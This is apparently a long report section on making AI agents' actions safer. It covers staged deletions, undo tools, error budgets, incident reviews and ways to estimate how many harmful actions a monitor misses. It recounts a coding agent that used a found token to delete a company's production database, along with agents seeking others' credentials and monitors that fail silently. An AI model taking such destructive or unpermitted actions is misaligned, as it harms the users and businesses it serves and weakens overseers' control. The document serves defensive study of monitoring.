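A bulk action can have its own canary. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old data files, and the agent finds 2,000 that seem to qualify. If it deletes a small batch first and then stops, a mistake in its selection may become apparent while most of the files still exist.

The right batch size depends on how many files the agent should have kept. The table gives the chance that a random first batch contains at least one of them.

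| Wrong files among the 2,000 | Batch of 20 | Batch of 50 | Batch of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 88% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 40 (2%) | 33% | 64% | 96% |
| 2 (0.1%) | 2% | 5% | 14% |

(These figures are slightly different from what 1 − (1 − p)^n gives, because the agent can't delete the same file twice.)

A batch of 20 is enough to expose a badly wrong search pattern. If 40 files are wrong, a batch of 150 is reasonable, because it would contain three of them on average, and if someone noticed, the other 37 would be safe. If only two are wrong, no small batch will reliably include either one. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the agent would have to delete about 1,550 of the 2,000 files.

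The first batch has to be random, or at least include files from every owner and folder. An agent that works from oldest to newest would start with the files people are least likely to miss, so problems would not appear until the end.

Someone also has to notice the mistake. Before the agent deletes the 150 files, a person or program can look up who owns each one and when anyone last opened it. This catches some errors before they do any harm. Deleting the batch then tests whether any other program still depends on the files, which the lookup may not reveal.

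A sensible sequence would be to check 150 random files, delete them, wait, delete another 500, wait again, and then delete the rest. Each wait should cover the normal use of the files. If an accounting program reads them at the end of each month, an afternoon without errors is little evidence that the rest are safe to delete. Keeping old files rarely causes problems, so waiting several weeks only uses some storage.

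The deletion tool should enforce the pauses. Otherwise, an agent could run all the batches in a row to finish the task, which would be no safer than deleting everything at once. The tool could refuse to delete more than 150 files until the waiting period is over and a person or program has confirmed that nothing broke. The person who approves the remaining deletions would then have results to look at as well as a prediction. Anyone who needs one of the first 150 files will still lose it unless the team can restore it.

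### Actions and damage that staging misses

Some actions have no smaller version to try first. An email to 5,000 customers can go to a few of them first, but sending a confidential file to one wrong person can't be staged. The agent at PocketOS deleted one production database, and Kiro deleted one environment. A team could rehearse such an action on a copy, but the copy may differ from the original in a way that changes the result.

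A canary also helps less when a small exposure does most of the damage. Google's calculation assumes that harm grows with traffic, and Google notes in a footnote that it leaves out incidents such as data leaks. An agent that publishes a password does about as much harm in 1% of sessions as in all of them.

Leaks are also hard to see in the usual metrics, because the service stays up, requests succeed, and nobody gets an error message. The same is true when an agent deletes a backup that nobody needs yet or replaces a correct price with a wrong but plausible one.

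A canary's metrics can even improve when the new code causes an outage. CloudKitchens had outages in which new code changed the format of its data in a way that the old code couldn't read. The canary had fewer errors than the control group because only the canary could read the new format. The company now also follows orders from start to finish, across all the services involved. Similarly, an overeager agent that looks for other people's access tokens whenever it hits a login error may finish more tasks than a careful agent, and a canary that measures completed tasks would favor it. A team that rolls out a new agent in stages should therefore also count the files, accounts and systems that each session touched outside its task.

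## Undo, error budgets and incident reviews

Some bad changes will get past the reviewer, the monitor and the canary. Site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running large services, takes this for granted and puts much of its effort into recovery. Over a long period,

share of time a service works = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time),

where both times are averages. Halving the repair time improves this share exactly as much as doubling the time between failures, and fast repair also helps with faults that nobody foresaw.

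Google's *Introduction* to its reliability book estimates that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which covers thousands of incident reports from 2010 to 2017, found that new software releases triggered 37% of outages and changes to settings triggered 31%. Changes may cause a smaller share of outages elsewhere. *Incidents*, an analysis from another large company, traces only about a third of the impact of incidents to changes, though it measures impact and not the number of outages.

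These figures show why engineers who face a broken service usually ask what changed recently and reverse it, often before they understand the fault. They don't measure how risky a change is, because they leave out the changes that caused no outage.

### Ways to undo a change

| Method | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Return the system to its state before the change | The change sent something outside, or altered data that the old version can't read |
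| Delayed deletion | Hide the item now and erase it days later | Nobody notices in time, or another command skips the delay |
| Snapshot | Save a copy just before the change | Restoring the copy erases work that people did afterward |
| Separate backup | Keep older copies in another place | The copies are out of date, or whoever made the mistake can delete them too |

Synchronized copies of a database are not a substitute for a backup. *SRE book notes*, an online summary of Google's book, explains that the system repeats a mistaken deletion in every copy, probably before anyone can stop it. The summary lists delayed deletion as the first defense against data loss and backups as the second. Delayed deletion uses extra storage, and Google Cloud advises customers that it is most worthwhile when they have only one copy of data their business depends on.

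*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent restoring it must already have permission to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change.

Even when all three hold, an undo can cause damage. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file and a colleague later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A merge tool removed only the agent's edit, and when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged. In another test, a command meant to undo the agent's last Git commit removed a colleague's newer commit instead. An undo tool should check whether anything has changed since the agent acted and, if so, ask a person before proceeding.

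Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use. They labeled 115 of the 203 tools that change something as irreversible. The labels are drafts, and when one of the two authors rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched. The count doesn't reflect how often agents use each kind of tool, so it is compatible with Anthropic's much lower estimate for actual tool calls.

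### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, the car-rental software company mentioned earlier. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

The agent had much more access than its user realized. It found a token, a string that lets a program log in, stored on the user's machine. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the company's complaint that it had created the token only to add and remove web domains and was never warned that the token could also delete data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The token had Railway's broadest access level, which covered everything in the customer's account. Railway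 also offered tokens limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

The agent used that token to send a single request to delete the volume that stored the database. Railway gave people who deleted a volume in its web dashboard 48 hours to change their minds, but it immediately ran deletion requests that a program sent directly.

Accounts of the backups differ. PocketOS said that Railway kept them on the same volume as the database, so they disappeared with it. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster. Railway recovered the database, two days after the deletion according to Mallett, and says the customer has all its data back. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the engineers used, but at least one must have survived a request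 that was supposed to erase everything.

PocketOS was lucky in that respect, because it couldn't restore the data itself. Its founder, Jer Crane, at first reported that three months of reservations were gone. Either a token with narrower permissions or a delay on the deletion would have prevented most of the harm, and neither requires a monitor to judge the agent's intent.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions that programs request, and to the deletion of backups. A delay on deleting volumes still doesn't affect a command to delete tables, which runs inside the database. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had deleted a group of tables asked for the same kind of rescue. Someone replied that the two cases were "very different scenarios".

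### Systems that let agents undo actions

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. The system rejects any action that has no matching undo, or replaces it with one that does. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. It records its starting state, tries a repair of at most 20 commands, and checks the service's health. If the service is worse than before, STRATUS reverses its changes, latest first, and can then try a different repair.

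With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 test problems. It solved 3 when it retried without undoing the failed attempt, and 2 when it had only one attempt. The sample is small and the model is old, but it is plausible that undoing failed repairs helps, since each one otherwise leaves more for the next attempt to fix. STRATUS's main weakness is that it measures health by counting alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines, so it would keep a repair that had erased data nobody was using at the time.

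*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's file changes in a temporary copy and holds its outgoing messages in an outbox. The system applies the changes and sends the messages only after checking the task as a whole. In a test, it stopped all 45 risky tasks before they did harm, compared with 14 for a set of more conventional defenses. The system's designers also built the tasks, and many of them involved leaked secrets, so the result is weak evidence of how many ordinary accidents the system would stop.

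The undo results are more directly useful. In all 15 trials, Cordon completely reversed a failed step and the agent could continue. The agent could never continue after Git's restore command, which left a median of 73 differences because it didn't remove new files that Git wasn't tracking. A team that relies on Git to undo an agent's work should test that it does.

Cordon can't recall a sent message. It can email a correction, but people will still have read the original. A team can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't do the same for a leaked customer list. When an action can't be reversed, the only "undo" is to delay it so that someone can cancel it first.

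Rolling back an agent can also leave its memory out of step with the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's memory, which can always be restored to an earlier point, from the world, which can only partly be restored. If a system restores an agent to the moment before it sent a confirmation, the agent may send it again. *Atomix* (2026) reports a stress test in which this happened. With a high rate of faults, a method that restored a checkpoint and replayed the work finished cleanly in 25% of runs, compared with 65% for Atomix's own method. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores memory and environment together and lets the agent keep information from its failed attempts.

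Agents also repeat actions when a confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on tasks such as renewing a subscription. The models completed 83.5% of runs when nothing went wrong. When the service carried out the request but its reply never arrived, they recovered in only 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying repeated the action in 53% of trials, which could charge a customer twice. Larger commercial models also did worse at recovering than at the original tasks.

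The most effective remedy was in the services rather than the agents. Three services used a request's identifying key to recognize and ignore repeats, and with those services the agents always recovered without creating a duplicate.

### An error budget for agents

An error budget is an amount of failure agreed in advance. Once a service exceeds it, risky changes stop until reliability recovers. Google defines the budget as one minus the availability target, so a service that aims to work 99.99% of the time has a budget of 0.01%, or about four minutes in a 30-day month. Google considers 100% the wrong target for almost any service, because users' own internet connections fail too often for them to tell 100% from 99.999%.

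Developers can use the error budget for whatever they like, including risky releases. Once it runs out, releases may stop for the rest of the quarter. This gives developers a reason of their own to use canaries, since a fault that reaches only 1% of users uses up less of the budget.

A budget for agents could count lasting harm:

lasting harm = actions reviewed × base rate × miss rate × share that can't be undone.

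Suppose a monitor reviews 100,000 actions a month, of which 100 are dangerous. If it misses 17% of the dangerous ones, as auto mode did on real overeager actions, 17 get through. If people can undo half of those, 8 or 9 a month do lasting harm.

Improving undo can reduce lasting harm as much as a large improvement to the monitor. If people could undo 90% of the actions the monitor misses instead of half, lasting harm would fall from 8.5 cases a month to 1.7. To get the same result by improving only the monitor, a company would have to cut the monitor's miss rate from 17% to 3.4%.

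A company with these numbers might set its budget at 10 cases a month. But the counts are small, so if cases are independent and average 8.5 a month, the total would exceed 10 by chance in almost one month in four. It would exceed a quarterly budget of 30 in about one quarter in six. Tracking the harm that people undid also helps, because those cases are about as common and come from the same failures.

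Minutes of downtime are roughly interchangeable, but deleting a production database shouldn't count the same as deleting a branch. It would make more sense to weight each deletion by the harm it does and let one of the worst kind use up the whole error budget. The budget also counts only the harm that somebody finds, so a team that doesn't look for harm will always appear to be within it.

When the error budget runs out, I think the team should take away the agents' permission for actions that are hard to undo, or allow those actions only with a fresh backup. Agents could still read files and edit local copies. The team would also stop widening permissions until it had fixed the main cause of the harm. Making people approve everything again could make matters worse, since people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the monitor did in Anthropic's tester study.

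### Stopping one agent

An error budget works over weeks and across many agents, whereas auto mode's limit of three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, works within minutes on a single agent. If nobody is there to ask, reaching the limit ends the session. Anthropic describes the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

Unlike the error budget, which counts harm that got through, the limit counts only attempts that the monitor blocked, so a disastrous deletion that the monitor allows doesn't count toward it. At auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions for false alarms alone to produce twenty blocks, so an agent that gets there sooner is probably doing something unusual. Three blocks in a row are weaker evidence, because an agent may retry the same harmless command in slightly different words.

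A company needs both. It could also add up the blocks across all its agents, since a sudden rise after a new model or prompt may be visible before anyone finds harm.

### When to interrupt a person

Google sorts the output of its monitoring by what a person has to do.

- An alert means that someone must act immediately.
- A ticket means that someone must act, but a few days' delay will do no damage.
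- A log is a record that nobody reads unless something else gives them a reason to.

Software should do the interpreting and notify a person only when they need to act. Google also says an on-call engineer should handle at most two events per 8-to-12-hour shift, which leaves time to fix the problem, restore the service and write a review. With more than two, engineers can't investigate properly or learn from what happened. If they regularly get fewer than one per shift, Google considers keeping them on call a waste of their time.

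In the example above, the monitor would flag about 83 dangerous actions a month and, at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 400 harmless ones. That is 16 flags a day, and one in six is correct. If three people cover the day in eight-hour shifts, Google's cap allows six events a day. The comparison is loose, because a reviewer can dismiss some false alarms in a minute, whereas Google's events include the whole repair. Still, if a company sent every flag to the person on call, that person would probably start skimming them.

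Most flags don't need an urgent response, because the monitor has already blocked the action. A single block can go in the log, and a pattern of similar blocks can become a ticket. An alert makes sense when an agent has done harm or is still doing it, and a quick response would limit the damage. The alert should include what the agent changed, who is affected, how to reverse the change and how long that will remain possible.

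Delayed deletion can let a team handle a deletion as a ticket instead of an urgent alert. If a deleted database stays recoverable for 48 hours, someone can deal with it the next morning. But two days may be too short over a weekend, which is when PocketOS had its outage. The delay should be longer than the longest time a warning might go unread.

It also helps to write down the response to an incident beforehand. Google found that engineers with a "playbook" of prepared steps restored service about three times as fast as those who improvised. The first steps for an agent might be to pause it, cancel its access tokens and save its session log before starting the repair.

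### Incident reviews

After a serious failure, Google's engineers write a postmortem, a report that covers the incident's impact, what people did to limit it, its root causes, and follow-up actions meant to keep it from happening again (Google, 2017). Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common reasons for writing one, including any data loss, an outage visible to users that lasts beyond a certain length, and an incident in which the on-call engineer had to intervene.

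Reviewers of the PocketOS deletion would start with a timeline of the agent's commands. They would then ask why each safeguard failed: why the token was on the machine, why it could delete a database, why the request had no delay, and why the customer couldn't restore a backup. Each answer should lead to a specific task with an owner and a due date.

A "blameless" review looks for faults in the system, not for someone to punish. The review depends on people describing what they did, and they have a reason to hide it if they expect punishment. Incidents that set off no alert are the easiest to hide, and Google says reviews of them are the most valuable because they reveal gaps in monitoring.

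There is little evidence that such reviews reduce repeat failures. A later edition of Google's *Postmortem Culture* says the company's experience shows that a truly blameless culture makes systems more reliable. That judgment comes from people who know the practice well, but it isn't based on a comparison with teams that work differently, and reliable teams may find it easier to avoid blame. Reviews are more certain to be useful as data. Google could count the triggers of thousands of outages because its reviews used a standard format.

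Even a good review also doesn't help until someone does the follow-up work. Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, for example, happened before the company had finished the fixes from its November outage. To know whether its reviews work, a team should track how many follow-up tasks it finishes and how often the same cause returns.

AI agents now help find the causes of outages. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites one that assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find the cause by 25.8%. The review also cautions that all such results from live systems come from the companies that built the agents.

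### When an agent caused the incident

An agent's session log can contain everything the agent read and every command it ran, so investigators depend less on memory than they do when investigating people's actions. They should be more careful with the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it produced what he called a "written confession", listing the safety rules it had broken. It wrote that it had acted on its own to "fix" a credential mismatch.

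That may be true. But a model writes such an answer after the event, in response to a question that implies it did wrong, and it would produce a plausible story whether or not the story was true. People also give mistaken reasons for what they did, but investigators can run the model again.

The investigators would restore a copy of the system and the agent's session as they were just before the deletion, then let the agent continue from that point many times. Suppose it deletes the database in 12 of 50 runs. If they remove the credential mismatch and the agent deletes the database in only 1 of 50, the mismatch probably mattered. They can test other explanations this way, such as an ambiguous instruction or a misleading file name. The method requires the exact model version, which the provider may have withdrawn, and a copy close enough to the original that the agent behaves as it did before.

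Replays can also test a fix, within limits. If the agent deletes nothing in 50 runs with a new instruction, the true deletion rate in that situation could still be almost 6%. The team should also vary the situation, because an agent that has learned not to delete volumes might still delete tables. With retraining, one correction reaches every copy of the model, whereas each engineer has to learn a lesson separately. A bad correction also reaches every copy, so corrections need a staged release like any other change.

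Blameless reviews are useful even when an AI agent caused the incident, because the people involved could lose their jobs and will be more open if they aren't blamed. In the PocketOS deletion, these include whoever designed the token and whoever left it on the machine. In other incidents, someone approved the command. Blaming the agent can also end an investigation too early, just as blaming "human error" can. Limiting what the token could do would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent's reasons were.

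## Measuring what a monitor misses

When a monitor blocks a harmless command, the agent gets a refusal and the user may complain, but nobody gets an alert when the monitor allows a harmful one. The team may find out weeks later, when someone looks for a missing file, or never. To estimate the miss rate, the team first has to estimate how many harmful actions there were, which is the denominator problem that code review also has.

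Counting alarms doesn't measure what a monitor misses. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of recent sessions at one customer, Gusto, and describes this as evidence that the monitor is "doing real work". But at the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured on its own traffic, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include a false alarm even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

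A lack of alarms is even harder to interpret. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) uses its title as a name for measurements that look healthy while the system is failing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a clear case involving an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the model that graded them noted a suspected bug in 125. The automated check did not use these notes, because it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests.

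A team can estimate what its monitor misses by planting harmful actions, comparing the results of two checks, sampling what the monitor allowed, or counting the harm discovered later. Each method has a different weakness, so it makes sense to use more than one.

### Planting known cases

The most direct way to measure what a monitor misses is to plant harmful actions and count how many it catches. A team can insert these actions into recorded sessions and replay the sessions to the monitor, so that nothing dangerous runs. To test people, the team can change only the text of a permission prompt, as Anthropic did in its tester study.

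Planted cases also give an estimate of how many real ones there were. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace this idea in software to a 1972 proposal by Mills, who planted artificial defects before testing. If planted and real cases are equally hard to catch,

real cases ≈ real cases caught × planted cases / planted cases caught.

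Suppose a team plants 50 harmful actions and the monitor stops 40. If the monitor also stops 24 real ones that month, the team can estimate that there were 24 × 50/40 = 30 real ones and that the monitor missed 6. The formula is useless for a check that catches almost nothing, like the one on the ordering agent, because such a check finds almost nothing whether there are no harmful actions or hundreds.

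Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows how to do this on a larger scale:

1. Start with real coding sessions, and choose a kind of failure and a target severity for each.
2. Have a model edit the session to insert the failure.
3. Remove sessions that look implausible, such as those with a tool result but no matching tool call.
4. Have several other models, which know what the first one inserted, agree on a severity score.
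5. Give the session to the monitor without that information, and compare the scores.

Language models labeled the resulting 2,904 sessions, so a monitor scores well by agreeing with other models, which may share its blind spots. Apollo's researchers reviewed 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with 99, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

For years, airports have used threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb or other prohibited item into the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether they caught it, and in the European Union, screeners who miss too many must retrain. At one European airport, scores on these planted images predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. That is good evidence that planted cases can measure real performance. However, a reasonably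 reliable score took about 100 images per screener, and each of Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous prompt. Anthropic's result therefore describes the testers as a group and can't identify which of them were careful.

Mutation testing automates the planting of bugs in software. A program makes a small change to the code, such as deleting a statement or replacing "less than" with "greater than", and runs the existing tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If no test fails, the tests have a gap. During code review, Google shows the author and reviewers up to seven mutants per file that no test caught.

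Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, checked whether these artificial faults resemble the ones that matter. For 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google, they generated mutants of the code from before each fix. For about 70% of the bugs, the existing tests missed at least one mutant that was caught by the tests developers added with the fix. A developer who had written a test for that mutant would have had a good chance of preventing the bug.

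Among 50 of the remaining bugs, 23 had no obvious mutation that could represent them. Some of these came from subtle configuration changes, and others from code that correctly implemented the wrong behavior. Tests that use planted agent actions probably have a similar gap. It is easy to generate a hundred dangerous deletions, but harder to generate one that looks dangerous only to someone who knows what the user meant. Most of the real overeager actions that auto mode missed were of this second kind.

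Petrović and colleagues also found that on more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests caught either all of them or none. A thousand planted actions could therefore provide much less information than a thousand independent tests if most are variations on the same command. The team should vary the tool, the target, the owner and the wording of the user's request, and report results separately for each kind of action.

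### Easier or harder than the real thing

Planted cases can be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and colleagues that planted software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. But *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found that faults engineers had planted by hand were harder for tests to detect than real faults, while mutants, which are faults generated automatically, were about as hard to detect as real ones. Only one of the study's eight programs had real faults and the other seven had hand-planted ones, so differences between the programs could explain part of the result.

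The actions planted to test monitors vary just as widely. Auto mode caught far more in Anthropic's tester study than in the stress test by Ji and colleagues, and neither set of planted actions was a random sample of what agents do by accident.

A planted case can also be easy to catch because of flaws in how it was inserted. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method. In one sample, screeners saw flaws in about a quarter of the images. A screener could learn to spot these flaws instead of bombs, and a monitor could similarly react to an awkward edit in the session instead of the danger. One way to check is to insert harmless actions by the same process. If the monitor blocks those more often than ordinary harmless actions,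 it is probably reacting to the editing.

Human reviewers miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare (the prevalence effect), so a team that plants a dangerous prompt every hour will measure better performance than it gets on an ordinary day.

### Comparing two checks

Capture-recapture needs no planted cases. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. In the software version, two checks examine the same material separately. If the first finds n1 harmful items, the second finds n2, and m items are on both lists, then

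estimated total = n1 × n2 / m.

If the checks work independently, the first should catch the same share of the second's finds (m/n2) as of all harmful items (n1/total). Setting these shares equal gives total = n1 × n2 / m. Both lists should contain only confirmed harm, because a false alarm that only one check raises inflates the estimate.

According to Briand and colleagues, Eick and colleagues were the first to apply this to software inspections, in the early 1990s. Inspectors searched a design document separately before their meeting, and the overlap between their lists gave an estimate of the defects still in it. The team could then decide whether to inspect it again. Nobody knew the true number of defects, so Eick and colleagues could check the estimates only by asking the inspectors whether they seemed plausible, and the inspectors said they did.

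Anthropic's tester study allows a better check because the true number of dangerous commands, 1,053, is known. People stopped 143 of them, auto mode stopped 937, and 137 were stopped by both. The overlap gives an estimated total of 143 × 937/137 = 978, about 7% too low.

The estimated total sounds accurate, but a team wants to know how many commands the checks missed. The two checks together stopped 943 commands, so the estimate implies that both missed 35, when they actually missed 110. The method would also have put auto mode's miss rate at about 4% when it was really 11%. The total came out close only because auto mode had already found most of the commands. All of the small error in the total comes from undercounting the commands that neither check found.

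The estimate was too low because the checks tended to catch the same commands. Briand and colleagues also found that estimates were usually too low when they tested several versions of the method on eight inspections of requirements documents by professionals at NASA. Each document had between 15 and 29 known defects, and they calculated what every possible group of inspectors would have estimated. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough. With three, the version they recommend, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, was typically 27% too low. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most studies recommend the same version, but that there was too little experience of using it in practice.

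A person and a monitor are only two inspectors. A team could get more by running four different models over recorded sessions, but language models often miss the same things, so the estimate would probably still be too low. The method is most useful as a warning that many harmful actions remain undiscovered. If two checks find 20 harmful actions each and only 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80. The checks have found 35 of those between them, which leaves 45 undiscovered, and the true number is probably higher.

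Zhang and colleagues had two annotators read the same 80 conversations with the ordering agent. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and both flagged 8 of the same conversations. Treating either annotator's list as complete would have made the automated check look better than it was.

### Sampling what the monitor allowed

A team can also draw a random sample of the actions that the monitor allowed and have someone investigate each one properly. The reviewer should look up who owned the object and what happened afterward, since a second glance at the command would repeat the monitor's work with the same information. If the reviewer finds every harmful action in the sample,

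estimated misses = harmful actions found / share of allowed actions sampled.

Usually the reviewer finds no harm in the samples. By the rule of three, if n random samples contain no harm, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is the canary calculation in reverse, since a rate of 3/n would leave n samples clean only about 5% of the time. So 300 clean samples put the rate below about 1 in 100.

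If one allowed action in 10,000 is harmful, a team has to sample about 30,000 allowed actions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. Reviewing them would take 275 hours at 33 seconds each, the median decision time for the detailed prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. To estimate the rate to within about 30% either way, the team would need to find roughly 43 harmful actions, which would take about 430,000 reviews. Kim, Gu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Language models that almost never fail are hard to test because tight bounds on the failure rate require a prohibitive number of runs.

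A sample with no misses can therefore leave the catch rate very uncertain. In the error-budget example, a monitor reviewed 100,000 actions a month and stopped 83 of 100 dangerous ones. A random sample of 3,000 allowed actions has a 60% chance of containing none of the 17 misses. In that case, the rule of three would allow for up to about 100 misses among all the allowed actions, so the team could conclude only that the monitor catches at least 45% of dangerous actions.

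The rule also holds only if the reviewer recognizes every harmful action. If the reviewer would notice only 60% of them, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n.

Sampling finds more misses when the team focuses on actions where misses are likely. In Anthropic's tests, more than half of auto mode's misses were actions that the fast filter had flagged and the reasoning stage had then allowed, but only about 8% of harmless actions took that path. A reviewer who samples only actions that were flagged and then allowed should find misses about seven times as often as one who samples everything the monitor allowed. Deletions and changes to shared systems are also good actions to sample.

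The team still needs to review a random sample of the remaining actions, or it will never discover that it has misjudged where the danger is. That sample should include actions that bypassed the monitor, such as the file edits in the stress test by Ji and colleagues. The team needs to estimate the number of harmful actions in each group separately, then add the estimates. If the reviewer finds 7 harmful actions in half of the risky group and 1 in a tenth of the rest, the estimated total is 7 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 24. This total is very uncertain because the second group's estimate rests on a single harmful action.

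### Counting harm that surfaces later

The last method is to wait for problems to surface. The team collects incidents, restored backups and user complaints, traces each one to an agent's action, and checks whether the monitor saw that action and allowed it. Fagan's 82% figure for inspections came from the same kind of count.

Recent months always look better than they were, because some harm hasn't surfaced yet. The team can correct for this using its own history:

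eventual incidents ≈ incidents found so far / share usually found by this point.

If a company typically finds 60% of its incidents within a month, and it has found 6 from last month, it should expect about 10 in total.

The correction covers only harm that somebody eventually finds. Even then, people may blame the harm on something else, or keep quiet about a command they approved themselves. A rise in reports could mean that agents are doing more damage or that the company has made reporting easier.

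Despite the undercount, these incidents have the advantage over planted cases that they really happened. The team can add each incident to the test set with its original session and check whether a later version of the monitor would have stopped it.

### How little 52 cases establish

Anthropic built its set of real overeager actions in much this way. The set has only 52 cases because, for each one, an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice and label it. Auto mode missed 9 of the 52, or 17%.

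A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved that figure. A simple approximation for a 95% interval adds two misses and two catches to the results, giving 11 misses in 56, and then calculates

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

with p = 11/56 and n = 56. The result is an interval from about 9% to 30%. The monitor may miss one overeager action in eleven or nearly one in three.

| Test cases | Misses | 95% interval for the miss rate |
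|---|---|---|
| 52 | 9 | 9% to 30% |
| 200 | 34 | 12% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 170 | 15% to 19% |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. The interval for 52 cases includes the 11% that auto mode missed in the tester study, so those two results don't show that real overeager actions are harder to catch than obviously dangerous commands. The reasons for the misses do suggest that they are harder to catch.

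A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which cases were sampled. The 1,053 commands in the tester study give a narrow interval for the catch rate, 87% to 91%, but it applies to commands like the ones Anthropic chose. If a company's accidents look different, testing more of the same kind of command would narrow the interval without measuring how often the monitor catches those accidents. A set of 52 real cases can be more informative than 1,000 artificial ones, despite the wider interval.

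### A measurement routine

A company that runs agents every day could combine the four methods on a schedule like this one. The sizes are my suggestions for a medium-sized company.

| When | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Before any change to the monitor, or to the agent's model or prompt | Run about 400 varied planted cases |
| Every day | Send one planted action through the live system and confirm that the alert reaches a person |
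| Every week | Investigate 100 allowed actions, about half of them from risky groups |
| Every month | Trace incidents and complaints to the monitor's decisions, and add them to the test set |
| Every quarter | Replace part of the planted set, and have a second person label a sample of it |

The daily test takes little effort and would have exposed the fault in the ordering agent's check. The planted action should target a dummy object so that it does no harm if the monitor allows it.

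A company that changes the model in its monitor needs to measure the monitor again, even if the new model is more capable. In one of Apollo's test sessions, an agent assigned to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which made changes that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 scored it 5, and GPT-5.5 scored it 7. If the monitor blocked every action scored 6 or higher, it would have stopped the pipeline run only when using GPT-5.5. Claude models gave lower scores in general, so a company that switched models without adjusting the threshold could change its catch rate without noticing.

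Both versions of the monitor should judge the same planted cases, so that the comparison depends only on the cases where they disagree. Suppose the new version catches 28 of 400 cases that the old one missed, and misses 12 that the old one caught. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. With separate sets of cases, the team would need about 370 cases per version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 17% to 10%.

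Whoever tunes the monitor shouldn't see all the planted cases. When Apollo tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, it kept one set hidden from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, auto mode caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A team that looked only at the cases it had tuned on could easily have overestimated the improvement and overlooked the new misses.

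A new agent model can change the miss rate even if the monitor stays the same, because the new agent may make different mistakes. After a model change, the planted set should include sessions from the new agent, and the weekly sample should be larger for the first month. Clean samples from the old agent no longer count toward the rule of three. At 100 clean samples a week, it takes 30 weeks to show that fewer than about one allowed action in 1,000 is harmful, and many companies will have changed models again by then.

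## The catch rate of a whole system

A company that has just started using agents has no data on its own miss rate, so it has to plan with figures from published tests. Those figures suggest that a monitor will stop between a quarter and two thirds of harmful actions before they run. The range is wide because catch rates depend heavily on the kind of action and some actions never reach the monitor. Lasting harm depends even more on whether people can undo the actions that get through.

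### The measured rates side by side

| Check | Test conditions | Source | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | Defects in code, many studies | Boehm and Basili | 31% to 93%, median about 60% |
| One person reading code | Mostly planted bugs in small pieces of code | Akinola and Osofisan; Spadini and colleagues | 28% to 46% |
| Permission prompts during other work | One clearly dangerous command per session | Anthropic | 13.6% |
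| Permission prompts as the only task | At least a third of the prompts were bad | Hossain and colleagues; Yan; Wauters | 45% to about 67% |
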